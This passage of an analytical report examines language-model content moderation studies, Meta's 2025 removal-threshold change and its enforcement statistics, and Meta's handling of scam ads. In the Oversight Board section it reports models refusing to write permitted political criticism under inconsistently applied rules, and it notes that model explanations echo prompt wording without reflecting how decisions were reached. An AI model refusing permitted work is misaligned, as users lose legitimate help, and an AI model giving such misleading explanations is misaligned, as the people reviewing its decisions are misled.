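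The researchers judged 35% of the unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones to be violations. Gemini found 87% of these violations, with a precision of 80%. Bluesky's system necessarily scored zero, because the researchers had chosen posts that it had not labelled. The result still shows that a current model could find many of the violations that Bluesky's system had missed.

More capable or specialised models did not reliably perform better. GPT-5.6, a leading commercial model, scored below Gemma 4, which anyone can download. Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 4 to catch unsafe chatbot conversations, did much worse than Llama 4. Using its built-in categories instead of Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of only 0.14 and flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, none of which the researchers considered harmful.

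Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the detailed rules with past decisions, giving the models ten examples for each label and ten safe posts. With typical examples of each label, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy. With examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review, the models flagged far too many posts, often as rude. Examples also take longer to process. Gemma handled about 10 posts a minute with examples and 49 with the full policy. Examples also carry over a platform's mistakes, since the researchers judged that about one in six of the posts Bluesky had labelled were harmless.

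The study measured how many errors the models make but not whether those errors affect some groups more than others. It therefore cannot show whether language models share the bias against dialects and identity words found in earlier classifiers.

### When the rules allow more than one answer

The Bluesky experiment also varied how much of the policy the models received, from 242 words of label definitions to about 3,000 words that included principles, detailed criteria and exceptions. With the detailed criteria, models flagged roughly half as many random posts as with the definitions alone, and F1 rose by as much as 25%. The posts and models stayed the same, so many of the mistakes with the short prompt came from what it left out. Even the long version was incomplete, because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. The researchers used Hive's published criteria for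 the labels Hive assigns.

Even a full policy leaves some cases open to interpretation. Gemma and Qwen usually agreed, but Gemma labeled some posts rude that Qwen labeled safe. In these cases, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. When two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements, they preferred the same decision in only 40% of cases. A model cannot be reliably right about a post when people who know the policy well disagree on the answer.

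Developers usually score a model that moderates from written rules by how often it matches the human moderators. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), a paper by two Reddit employees, argues that this method counts a valid choice as a mistake when the rules allow either decision, and that most apparent model errors are of this kind. Reddit's communities write their own rules on top of the company's, and volunteers enforce them. The paper examined more than 193,000 decisions that a model had made on past Reddit content, none of which affected users.

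A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, audited each decision. It received the post, the rules and the proposed decision. It had to cite a rule, then determine whether the opposite decision was also supportable, and finally classify the proposed decision as robustly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible.

On a random sample of about 27,000 decisions from 398 communities, the moderating model's F1 against the human moderators was 46%, but the audit found 92% of its decisions defensible. When the model would have left up a post that moderators had removed, its decision was defensible about 80% of the time. The audit found that about 6% of the decisions on which the model and the moderators agreed had no adequate basis in the rules.

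An experiment with the community r/AskReddit gives the best evidence that vague rules cause some of the apparent errors. Its moderators have written their rules at three levels of detail, so the same 37,286 decisions could be audited three times with only the rule text changed.

| Rule text given to the auditing model | Decisions where the opposite was also supportable | Defensible decisions |
|---|---|---|
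| Titles only | 18.2% | 97.4% |
| Titles and short descriptions | 8.8% | 98.0% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 7.4% | 98.1% |

For removals alone, the share with a supportable alternative fell from 32% to about 10%. Most of the reduction came from adding a sentence or two of description, so platforms may be able to settle many unclear cases with little effort. O'Herlihy and Català do not think every rule should be this specific, because general principles let moderators deal with new situations and are harder to exploit.

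The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditing model is lenient enough to pass 97% of decisions based on rule titles alone. In a second sample, which included more disputed cases, it passed 87% of all the moderating model's decisions but only 81% of those that contradicted a moderator, so disagreement with a moderator was still a sign that a decision might be wrong. The audit's correlation with human judgement was 0.66, measured on only 30 cases. The audit was also run 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of them chosen because the verdict had already proved unstable. In 44 of the 100 cases, the auditing model called the same decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of the runs.

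An audit of single decisions can't detect discrimination in how a model applies a vague rule. Suppose a rule on insults permits either decision on a thousand similar posts, and a model removes the ones written in one dialect and leaves up the rest. Each decision would be defensible under the rule, but the pattern would be discriminatory. Detecting it would require a comparison between groups, like the tests of toxicity classifiers that changed one identity word at a time.

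### Reclaimed slurs and the missing speaker

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that targets them, using it among themselves to show pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether language models can tell reclaimed uses from hostile ones. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs that target Black people, gay people and women, respectively. At least five members of the relevant community annotated each post, and by majority vote they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed. The paper tested four systems built for moderation and four general-purpose models, mostly from 2024, and included Perspective for comparison.

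WildGuard, one of the systems built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, along with nearly all the hostile ones. Its makers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, so this result is better evidence of how it performs on social media than of how well it does its intended job. No other system flagged every reclaimed post, but none was reliable. Agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts, where zero is the level expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, almost every system scored below zero. A program that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only two of the tested setups were more accurate than that.

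Systems built for moderation were, as a group, no better than general-purpose models. Whether a post with reclaimed language stays up may therefore depend on which supplier a platform uses, and Chance and Chang regard this as a problem of governance as well as model quality.

In some failures, the model clearly misapplied its policy. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. On a fair reading, that definition doesn't cover a reclaimed slur used as a friendly greeting within the group, but the system flagged many reclaimed uses as hate. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma is less clear. It prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so a friendly use of a slur could fall under either part.

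Chance and Chang then tried to improve the prompts by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 improved for four systems and fell for two. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, one of the largest gains, after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. But its violation scores fell for hostile posts as well as reclaimed ones, and the researchers conclude that it became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. A platform that made this change would wrongly remove fewer posts but miss more abuse.

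The comparison also put models with the basic prompt at a disadvantage. The annotators had instructions to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't include that assumption. The prompt with definitions did, so part of the later improvement may come from this one added fact.

Real platforms usually don't know a user's race or sexuality. They could ask users or infer these from their other posts, but many users would object to both. Majumdar and colleagues mention a related gap in their study, where the models judged each Bluesky post without the conversation around it. A reply can be rude or friendly depending on what it answers. Platforms have the conversation and could add it to the prompt without changing the model.

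### Limits of control through a prompt

Neumann and colleagues argue that a policy in a prompt can't fully control a model because the model is also following other instructions. AI developers train their models to prioritize the developer's instructions over those of business customers and users. A platform's moderation policy therefore ranks below instructions that the platform may not be able to see. Their short paper includes no experiments, but other studies support parts of the argument.

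*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often commercial models refused repeated requests to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more content related to Israel, and in September GPT-5 began refusing content about abortion medication. OpenAI had announced neither change. The results show that a model's treatment of a topic can change while the customer's prompt stays the same, although the study measured refusals to repeat text rather than moderation decisions. A platform can prevent unannounced changes by running its own copy of an open-weight model like gpt-oss-safeguard, but it must then accept whatever the model learned in training.

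A model's explanation is a poor check on whether it followed the policy. When Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, the models' explanations used many words from those definitions, regardless of the decision. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why a use of the anti-Black slur was *derogatory*. A user reading such an explanation could reasonably believe that the model had used the definition to reach its decision, when it may only have repeated the wording.

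Neumann and colleagues are also concerned about how models affect the volunteer moderators who apply the rules. Moderators learn how their community talks by handling its disputes, and they revise the rules as its norms change. If a model handles the disputes, moderators lose that experience, and they may start writing rules to suit the model instead of the members. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision when a user contests it.

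### Refusals to write political criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measured how often models refuse to generate text, not how often they remove users' posts. In March 2026, the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board sent all the requests from an internet address in Australia and included no moderation policy in the prompt.

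When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59% respectively, Llama 4 Maverick refused none and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no political opinion, or for content justifying or satirising violence, the models refused about equally often for both groups.

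Some refusals cited the law of the leader's country. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, declined to criticise the King of Thailand and mentioned Thai laws against insulting the monarchy, which did not apply to a user in Australia. Other refusals cited rules that the models applied inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes replied that it couldn't criticise any head of state, but produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in every attempt.

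The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of requests about the other permissive places.

These figures do not show that the same models would remove criticism of the same governments, because refusing to write a flyer is a different task from judging someone else's, and a moderation prompt would include a policy. The study is still useful for thinking about bad rules. If a company told a model to enforce Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy everywhere, a better model would find more of the forbidden criticism, so its measured accuracy would rise as it suppressed more legitimate political speech.

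### Which errors a better model could cure

When a moderation model fails, its developers have to decide what to fix. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, describe how TikTok does this for a model that judges video and live streams from images, sound and text. The company uses it in more than 100 regions. The method sorts failures into five classes, each with its own remedy:

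- Filters that clean the training data discard too many noisy recordings and minority languages. Developers should change the filters, since giving rare examples more weight can't bring back a type of example that the filters removed entirely.
- The model has had too little early training on speech, and needs more until its results stop improving.
- The model has learned to transcribe words but not to use tone or background sound. Training it to continue a sentence from a piece of audio helps.
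- Later training in following instructions has weakened its ability to recognise speech. The same exercise, done earlier, reduces the loss.
- Developers have chosen the version that transcribes best, although another moderates better. They should test moderation directly.

With the same training budget, a version of a model trained to reason about audio made more transcription errors than one trained mainly to transcribe (about 30% against 20% on a multilingual test). But it was better at finding sexual violations, scoring 0.565 against 0.459 on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, and somewhat better at finding violent ones.

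All five causes are in the training data or the training process. The method doesn't cover unclear rules, badly chosen thresholds, weak review or appeals that never lead to a correction. Its main measure of moderation doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't reveal a bad one. The test data also hides unclear rules, because a post counts as a confident violation only if that label leads the next by at least two annotators' votes. This scope is reasonable for a paper about building models, but a platform that relied on this method alone would treat a vague rule as a training problem and could spend months needlessly retraining its model.

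Testing three changes, one at a time, on the same disputed posts would help separate the causes. If a stronger model with the same prompt judges the posts correctly, the first model was misapplying the rule. If the first model judges them correctly when given a fuller rule or the surrounding conversation, it lacked context. If careful people with the same rule and information reach the model's decision, and the people affected still have good grounds to object, the rule is at fault. The r/AskReddit and Bluesky experiments tested the second kind of change, but none of these studies tested all three.

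Models can already apply a rule very accurately when it is clear and the text contains the information needed to apply it. The Oversight Board used CoPE, a language model built to classify text by written criteria, to sort its 13,524 responses into refusals and compliance. Staff wrote separate criteria for each kind of request and revised them until CoPE's results matched their own labels. CoPE's labels then matched the human labels on 380 of 390 responses that staff had set aside. This task was much easier than judging a slur, since most refusals are short and explicit, and the human reviewers almost never disagreed about them.

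A better model would therefore probably fix many clear misapplications of the policy, such as Llama Guard's treatment of friendly greetings as hate. It would help less where context is missing, because no model can infer from a single sentence a fact that isn't there. It could make better use of a conversation or an account's history, but only if the platform changed the deployment to supply them. Chance and Chang suggest sending categories that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers and giving the communities concerned a say in the policy. Those reviewers would also need the missing context to avoid guessing.

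## Meta's change of removal thresholds in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would remove fewer posts. He complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" in a video covered in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Automated filters would now scan only for illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported the post. Meta would also raise the confidence threshold its software had to meet before acting on a post. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* gives drugs and terrorism as examples of the filters' remaining targets, and suggests that this recalibration might be the most important change announced that day.

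In the previous section, researchers applied new models to existing rules. Here Meta kept most of its models and changed their objective, which makes the episode close to a natural experiment on objectives. Under the cost rule given earlier, a higher threshold means Meta now treats a wrongful removal as worse, relative to a missed violation, than it did before. If the explanation based on objectives is right, wrongful removals should fall and missed violations should rise, even if the classifiers don't improve.

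Meta made other changes at the same time, which make the result harder to interpret. It dropped some restrictions on speech about immigration and gender and renamed its Hate Speech standard "Hateful Conduct". Kayyali (2025), in *Meta's Content Moderation Changes are Going to Have a Real World Impact*, objected that the new text specifically allows more hateful content about transgender people, immigrants and women. A looser rule reduces the number of violations even if users post the same things as before. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the US and began recommending political posts again, which exposes politicians to more comments of every kind.

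### Mistakes and prevalence in Meta's reports

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals were mistakes. According to *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then audited its automated systems and switched off those that erred too often. It gave other classifiers additional signals, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. By late February, according to *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025), mistakes had "measurably decreased" with no meaningful effect on the prevalence of violating content. Additional signals improve the model and extra review adds oversight, so only some of these changes test whether the objective was causing the errors.

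Meta kept proactively hiding bullying and other harmful content from teenagers. It evidently considers a missed violation more serious when a child may see it.

The first table sets out what Meta has claimed about its mistakes. A dash means that Meta's summary for the period gave no figure.

| Period | Claim about mistakes | Precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | One or two in ten removals wrong (December) | 80–90% (implied) | – |
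| Q1 2025 | US mistakes halved since Q4 2024 | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down more than 75% on a weekly basis | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | About one in ten removals wrong, worldwide | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | About 36.5 million on Facebook, 16.2 million on Instagram |
| Q4 2025 | Rate steady, apart from a bug | – | More than doubled for "a very brief period" |
| Q2 2026 | – | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | – |

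The second table gives prevalence, as a share of content views. Where Meta's summary gave only a direction, the table does too.

| Period | Violent and graphic, Facebook | Violent and graphic, Instagram | Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | Bullying, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Up | Down | Down | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | – | – | – | 0.07–0.08% |
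| Q2 2025 | Up | – | – | Up | – |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Up | Up | 0.06–0.07% | Up |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.09–0.10% | 0.10–0.11% | 0.09–0.11% | – |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | 0.14–0.15% | 0.07–0.08% | – | – |

In each report, Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged, with a few exceptions. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception in every report from the first quarter of 2025 on, and its measured prevalence roughly tripled over eighteen months.

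Meta attributed the increase in early 2025 partly to its work to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a further increase to that work alone. Meta itself thus reports the trade-off that the objective explanation predicts. The later changes are harder to interpret. Meta attributed the increase in the third quarter mainly to new training for the reviewers who label its samples, the fall in the fourth to adjusted detection software, and the increase in 2026 to real-world events.

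Meta reported the bug in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025 despite its title, but did not say which system failed or for how long. If other mistakes continued at the third quarter's rate of about 570,000 a day across the two platforms, the bug added at least another 570,000 on each day it lasted. A short failure like this barely changes a quarterly average, and it could have happened without any change to the thresholds. Of the four explanations, deployment structure fits the bug best, because a fault in one shared piece of software can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone corrects it.

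### One removal in ten, one post in a thousand

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave two error rates: less than 0.1% of all content posted by users was removed by mistake, and about one in ten removals was a mistake. These rates are consistent because Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and a tenth of 1% is 0.1%.

In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale reported false-positive counts from the same release that add up to about 52.7 million wrongful removals in three months. Meta says that users produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content in that time. If the total was 200 billion, the mistakes were 0.026% of it, and they could have nearly quadrupled before the figure passed 0.1%. The share of all content is the relevant risk for someone who writes a harmless post, but one in ten is the better guide to whether Meta was wrong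 to remove a post it has just taken down.

To estimate precision, Meta draws samples of the content it has acted on, and people label each item as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) adds that two people may check the same item, with a third to break a tie, and that the result comes with a 95% confidence range. The measurement covers "the majority" of enforcement actions, in several languages. (The page's worked example contains a slip: it describes the 9,800 correct removals out of 10,000 as incorrect.)

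The reviewers judge removals by Meta's rules, so a removal that was correct in December 2024 may count as a mistake a month later because the rule changed. The range accounts only for random sampling error, so it would not widen if all the reviewers misread the same dialect in the same way.

A larger problem is that an average can hide errors in the smaller categories. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. To count false positives, Meta therefore measures precision separately for each type of harm and adds up the results. Suppose Facebook removes 350 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 10 million posts for violence with 90% precision. Overall precision is 91.9%. If half the removals for violence were mistakes, overall precision would still be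 90.8%.

The figures from before and after the change are hard to compare. Meta's estimate for December 2024 left out its actions against large spam attacks. If the later averages include them, precision could have risen without any improvement in how Meta handles ordinary speech.

### Fewer removals or better ones

The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong, so it can fall when either does. Social Media Today, a trade news site, objected to Meta's claims in 2025 because less enforcement inevitably means fewer mistakes, and said that action against bullying had dropped steeply. Meta acknowledged that it was acting on less content across a range of policy areas, and that appeals and restored posts had also fallen.

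The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, analyzed Meta's own reports and found that automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). These numbers can't include spam, which alone accounts for hundreds of millions of removals a quarter.

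A cut of that size would have halved the number of mistakes even if the share of removals that were wrong had stayed the same. Meta's first claim, that US mistakes fell by half, could therefore be true without any improvement in accuracy. With half as many removals, mistakes would fall by 75%, as Meta later claimed, only if the share that were wrong also halved. This fits if two in ten removals were wrong in December 2024 and one in ten were wrong afterwards. If the starting point was one in ten, which Meta's estimate also allows, accuracy did not improve and removals must have fallen by three-quarters. The comparison is rough, because the claims concern all kinds of mistake in the US, while the precision figures are global and the 35 million covers only some policies.

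The effect on errors also depends on how Meta cut removals. Switching off a whole system eliminates its correct and wrongful removals in the proportion it made them. Raising a threshold eliminates the lowest-scoring removals first, which are the most likely to be mistakes if the classifier is reasonably good, as in the worked example near the start.

If 80% to 90% of the earlier 35 million removals were correct, and about 90% of the later 17.2 million were, Meta made 1.8 to 5.3 million fewer wrongful removals and 12.5 to 16 million fewer correct ones. By the cost rule, that exchange is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least 2.4 to 9 times as bad as a missed violation, depending on the accuracy of the earlier removals. The required ratio is probably lower, since some of the posts that Meta stopped removing no longer broke any rule.

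The objective explanation passes this part of the test. Meta substantially changed the total number of mistakes within months, mostly by deciding to act less. The published precision figures are averages for a whole platform, so they don't show whether the pattern of mistakes also changed.

### The proactive rate

Meta used to publicize its proactive rate, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines as the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. Facebook reported a rate of about 97% for hate speech in 2021. That October, the Wall Street Journal described internal documents in which Facebook staff estimated that the company was removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform.

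Suppose users write 100,000 hateful posts, each seen equally often. Facebook removes 4,000 of them, and its software finds 3,880 of those before any user complains. The proactive rate is 97% and recall is 4%. If user reports then led to another 4,000 removals, recall would double to 8%, but the proactive rate would fall to 48.5%. A manager with a proactive-rate target would have a reason to prefer the first result.

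Facebook replied in 2021 that prevalence was the better measure and that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half. The first point was fair, because prevalence at least includes what the company missed. But the company still uses the proactive rate. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee in May that its systems had found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion fake accounts it acted on in the last quarter of 2025 before anyone reported them. The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026) relays a similar figure of over 97% for child sexual exploitation material in the first half of 2026.

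Precision has the same limitation because it is also a share of what the company removed. A platform that removed only one post a year would score 100% on both measures if the post was clearly illegal and the platform removed it before anyone reported it.

### Measuring prevalence with AI

Prevalence is the only remaining published measure of what Meta misses, and it depends heavily on who labels the samples. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Meta said this came from better reviewer training and new review procedures rather than a real rise in prevalence.

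In March 2026, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI tools to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. It was also deploying more advanced AI to enforce the rules. Meta's next *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

This kind of improvement can be partly illusory if the models that enforce the rules make the same mistakes as the models that measure the result. Suppose that 1,000 in every million views are of violating content, and that human reviewers would recognise all of it. A model detects the violation in 800 of those views and misses it in 200, perhaps because the posts are in a dialect it classifies poorly. Measured with this model, prevalence is 0.08%, whereas human reviewers would put it at 0.10% for the same content.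 If the company then uses the same model for enforcement and removes half of what it detects, measured prevalence falls by half, to 0.04%, but actual prevalence falls by only 40%, to 0.06%. The 200 missed views remain uncounted and now make up a third of all views of violating content, up from a fifth.

Errors would do less damage if the two systems did not share them. A measuring tool that missed a random fifth of violations would always count 80% of the true figure, so the trend would still be right.

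How much the errors overlap at Meta is unknown, but models trained on the same written standards and old labels probably share some errors. Since early 2025, Meta has also used language models to take posts out of the queue for human review when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless. A violation that a model wrongly clears at that stage may never reach a person, and a similar model may clear it again if it turns up in the prevalence sample. However, the 2026 report shows violent and graphic content rising on both platforms, so whatever method Meta used did not hide every problem. Tired human reviewers also make mistakes, and Meta says its models already outperform people in some policy areas.

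Meta could resolve much of this doubt by having people label part of every sample and publishing how often they disagree with the model in each language. It could also publish one quarter's prevalence measured with both human labels and model labels. The precision measurement is less open to this doubt for now, because Meta says people still apply the labels for it.

### Comments on US lawmakers

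In June 2026, CCDH published *Safety Off*, the largest outside study of what happened to abuse on Facebook after the change. *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, an article in WIRED, reports that the researchers collected nearly 8 million comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. The comments came from the six months before and after the change. An AI system picked out those that probably broke Meta's current rules. According to Ynetnews, the system used the language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and manual checks put its accuracy at about 79%.

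Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) reports an overall rise in abusive comments from 24,000 to 78,000. Over the same period, the total number of comments in the sample rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the abusive share rose from about 1.1% to 1.4%.

| | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
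|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Bullying grew exactly as fast as commenting overall. Threats and hate per comment rose by about two-thirds, much less than the fourfold increase in the headlines. The raw count is still the right measure for a politician who has to read the threats. But Meta's separate decision to recommend more political content probably contributed to that count, so the rate per comment is a better measure of the effect of weaker enforcement.

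The rates do not closely follow the announced policy. Meta said it would stop looking for minor violations and keep looking for severe ones, so bullying should have increased most and calls for murder least. One possible reason for the opposite result is that Meta also scaled back its search for threats, as CCDH maintains. Another is that Americans were making more threats everywhere. Dreier Roundtable's *Threats against Congress soar in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the US Capitol Police, who investigated 9,474 threats and other concerning communications in 2024 and 14,938 in 2025. This 58% increase is close to the two-thirds increase calculated from CCDH's numbers. The police count includes social media posts, so some of it may come from Facebook, but it had also risen in each of the previous two years.

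The AI system's mistakes are a smaller worry. An accuracy of 79% across all 8 million comments would mean well over a million errors, far more than the roughly 100,000 comments it flagged, so the figure probably describes how often people agreed with a flag. If a fifth of the flags were wrong in both periods, the comparison still holds. For errors alone to account for the rise in the rate of threats, the share of correct flags would have had to drop from 79% to about 48%. A scrape also misses comments that had already been deleted, and older comments had more time to be deleted, so the earlier period looks a little cleaner than it was.

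Meta responded that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025" (quoted in The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). It added that it could not address the study's claims because it had not received the report before publication. Meta's statement may be true without contradicting CCDH, because prevalence is an average over everything that people view on the platform, and comments under the posts of 100 politicians are a tiny part of that. The statement does not cover threats. It also covers a year that began with a looser definition of hateful conduct, while CCDH made a fairer comparison by applying the new definition to both periods.

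WIRED had sent Meta a list of the abusive comments cited in the study. Meta did not comment on them, but many disappeared from Facebook hours before publication. If Meta deleted them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules and that it had missed them, though the people who wrote them could also have deleted them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) has a stake in the outcome. *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse*, its open letter to Zuckerberg, calls for proactive enforcement to return before the November 2026 elections. A stronger version of its study would also follow comments on the same politicians on a platform that had not changed its rules. If threats rose just as fast there, the political climate would be the more likely cause.

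The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar increase. JNS's opinion piece *The data makes it undeniable* (2026) cites the ADL's count of antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress, which rose from 6.5 to 29.9 a day. This is also a raw count, so it has the same weakness. Meta denies that its policy caused the increase in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

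Another ADL project tested Meta's handling of user reports, which were meant to make up for less automation. Enforcement against lesser violations now depends on users reporting posts and Meta acting on the reports. In CCDH's figures, user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million while automatic removals fell by almost 18 million. The ADL's researchers reported 150 accounts and 103 posts on Instagram that they considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). Some of the rest may have been within Meta's rules, which are narrower than the ADL's idea of hate. But in 20 cases Instagram replied that it did not have the capacity to review the report, a problem that a different removal threshold would not have fixed.

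## Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Advertisers pay Meta to show their posts, so Meta loses revenue when it bans one. In November 2025, Reuters began publishing stories about this trade-off, based on internal Meta documents. They reported that Meta's software had already flagged many of the advertisers behind scam ads, but the company kept selling ads to them. This under-enforcement may therefore be how Meta intended the system to work.

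### The figures in the documents

| Figure | What it is | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods | Internal projection, late 2024 | "Rough and overly-inclusive"; the true figure is lower |
| 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads shown a day | Internal estimate, December 2024 | None reported |
| $7 billion a year from those ads | Internal estimate, late 2024 | None reported |
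| Ban only if the software is at least 95% certain of fraud | Policy | None reported |
| Enforcement may cost at most 0.15% of revenue in the first half of 2025 | Limit on one team | From a revenue projection, "not a hard limit" |
| Higher auction prices for suspected scammers | Policy, introduced in 2024 | Meant to make them less competitive |

The public can't inspect the documents, so these figures depend on Reuters' reading of them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the 10.1% estimate and the 0.15% figure exist but disputed what they mean. Later lawsuits and news reports mostly repeat Reuters' numbers and add little independent confirmation.

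The 10.1% figure covers ads for illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as scams. The high-risk scam ads alone brought in about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The 15 billion figure evidently counts each time an ad appears to a user, not the number of different ads. Together with the $7 billion, it implies that Meta earned about $1.28 for every thousand times it showed a high-risk scam ad.

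The 0.15% limit, about $135 million, applied to the team that vets questionable advertisers. It covered revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. Even if the team made no mistakes, it could have eliminated only about 4% of the $3.5 billion that high-risk scam ads brought in every six months. Stone's claim that this was not a hard limit is plausible, because Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The 2025 cut alone equals 2.8% of revenue, far more than the limit would allow unless other teams made most of the cuts or honest advertisers bought most of the freed ad space.

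Advertisers had other protections besides the 95% rule. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for financial fraud, and some big spenders received more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Under the cost rule from the first section, the best threshold is C_r/(C_r + C_m), where C_r is now the cost of a wrongful ban and C_m the cost of a missed scammer. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore best when C_r is 0.95/0.05, or 19, times C_m. If Meta chose the threshold to minimise its expected costs, it considered one wrongful ban as bad as 19 missed scammers.

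Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that anyone at Meta calculated this ratio, and it need not reflect unusual concern for honest advertisers. Revenue alone could produce it. Suppose every advertiser pays Meta an amount R, and a scammer also costs Meta an amount H in fines, complaints and lost users. Banning an honest advertiser costs Meta R. Keeping a scammer costs it H but brings in R, for a net cost of H − R. The rule then becomes:

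p ≥ R / (R + (H − R)) = R / H

With a threshold of 0.95, a scammer's payments to Meta would cover 95% of the harm the scammer causes the company. If the payments exceeded the harm, Meta would lose money by banning a scammer even if it were certain of the fraud.

In one document, Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. A November 2024 document concluded that the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk would almost certainly exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement. Banning these advertisers would therefore lose Meta money if fines were the only consideration. Meta does ban some scammers, so it presumably considers other harms to its business, such as losing users' trust.

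Victims' losses affect this calculation only if Meta has to pay for them or if they drive users away. To stay in business, a scammer has to take at least as much from victims as it spends on ads. If Meta also had to pay for that minimum loss, the threshold would fall from 95% to R/(H + R), or about 49%. Counting the losses of honest businesses that Meta bans by mistake would raise it again.

The inference also assumes that the software's scores are accurate probabilities. If only 80% of advertisers with a score of 0.95 were scammers, the implied cost ratio would be 4, not 19.

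### Charging suspected scammers more

Advertisers bid for space in an online auction. Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud before the bidding starts. Suspected scammers whose estimate is too low for a ban have to pay more to win, which Meta calls a "penalty bid".

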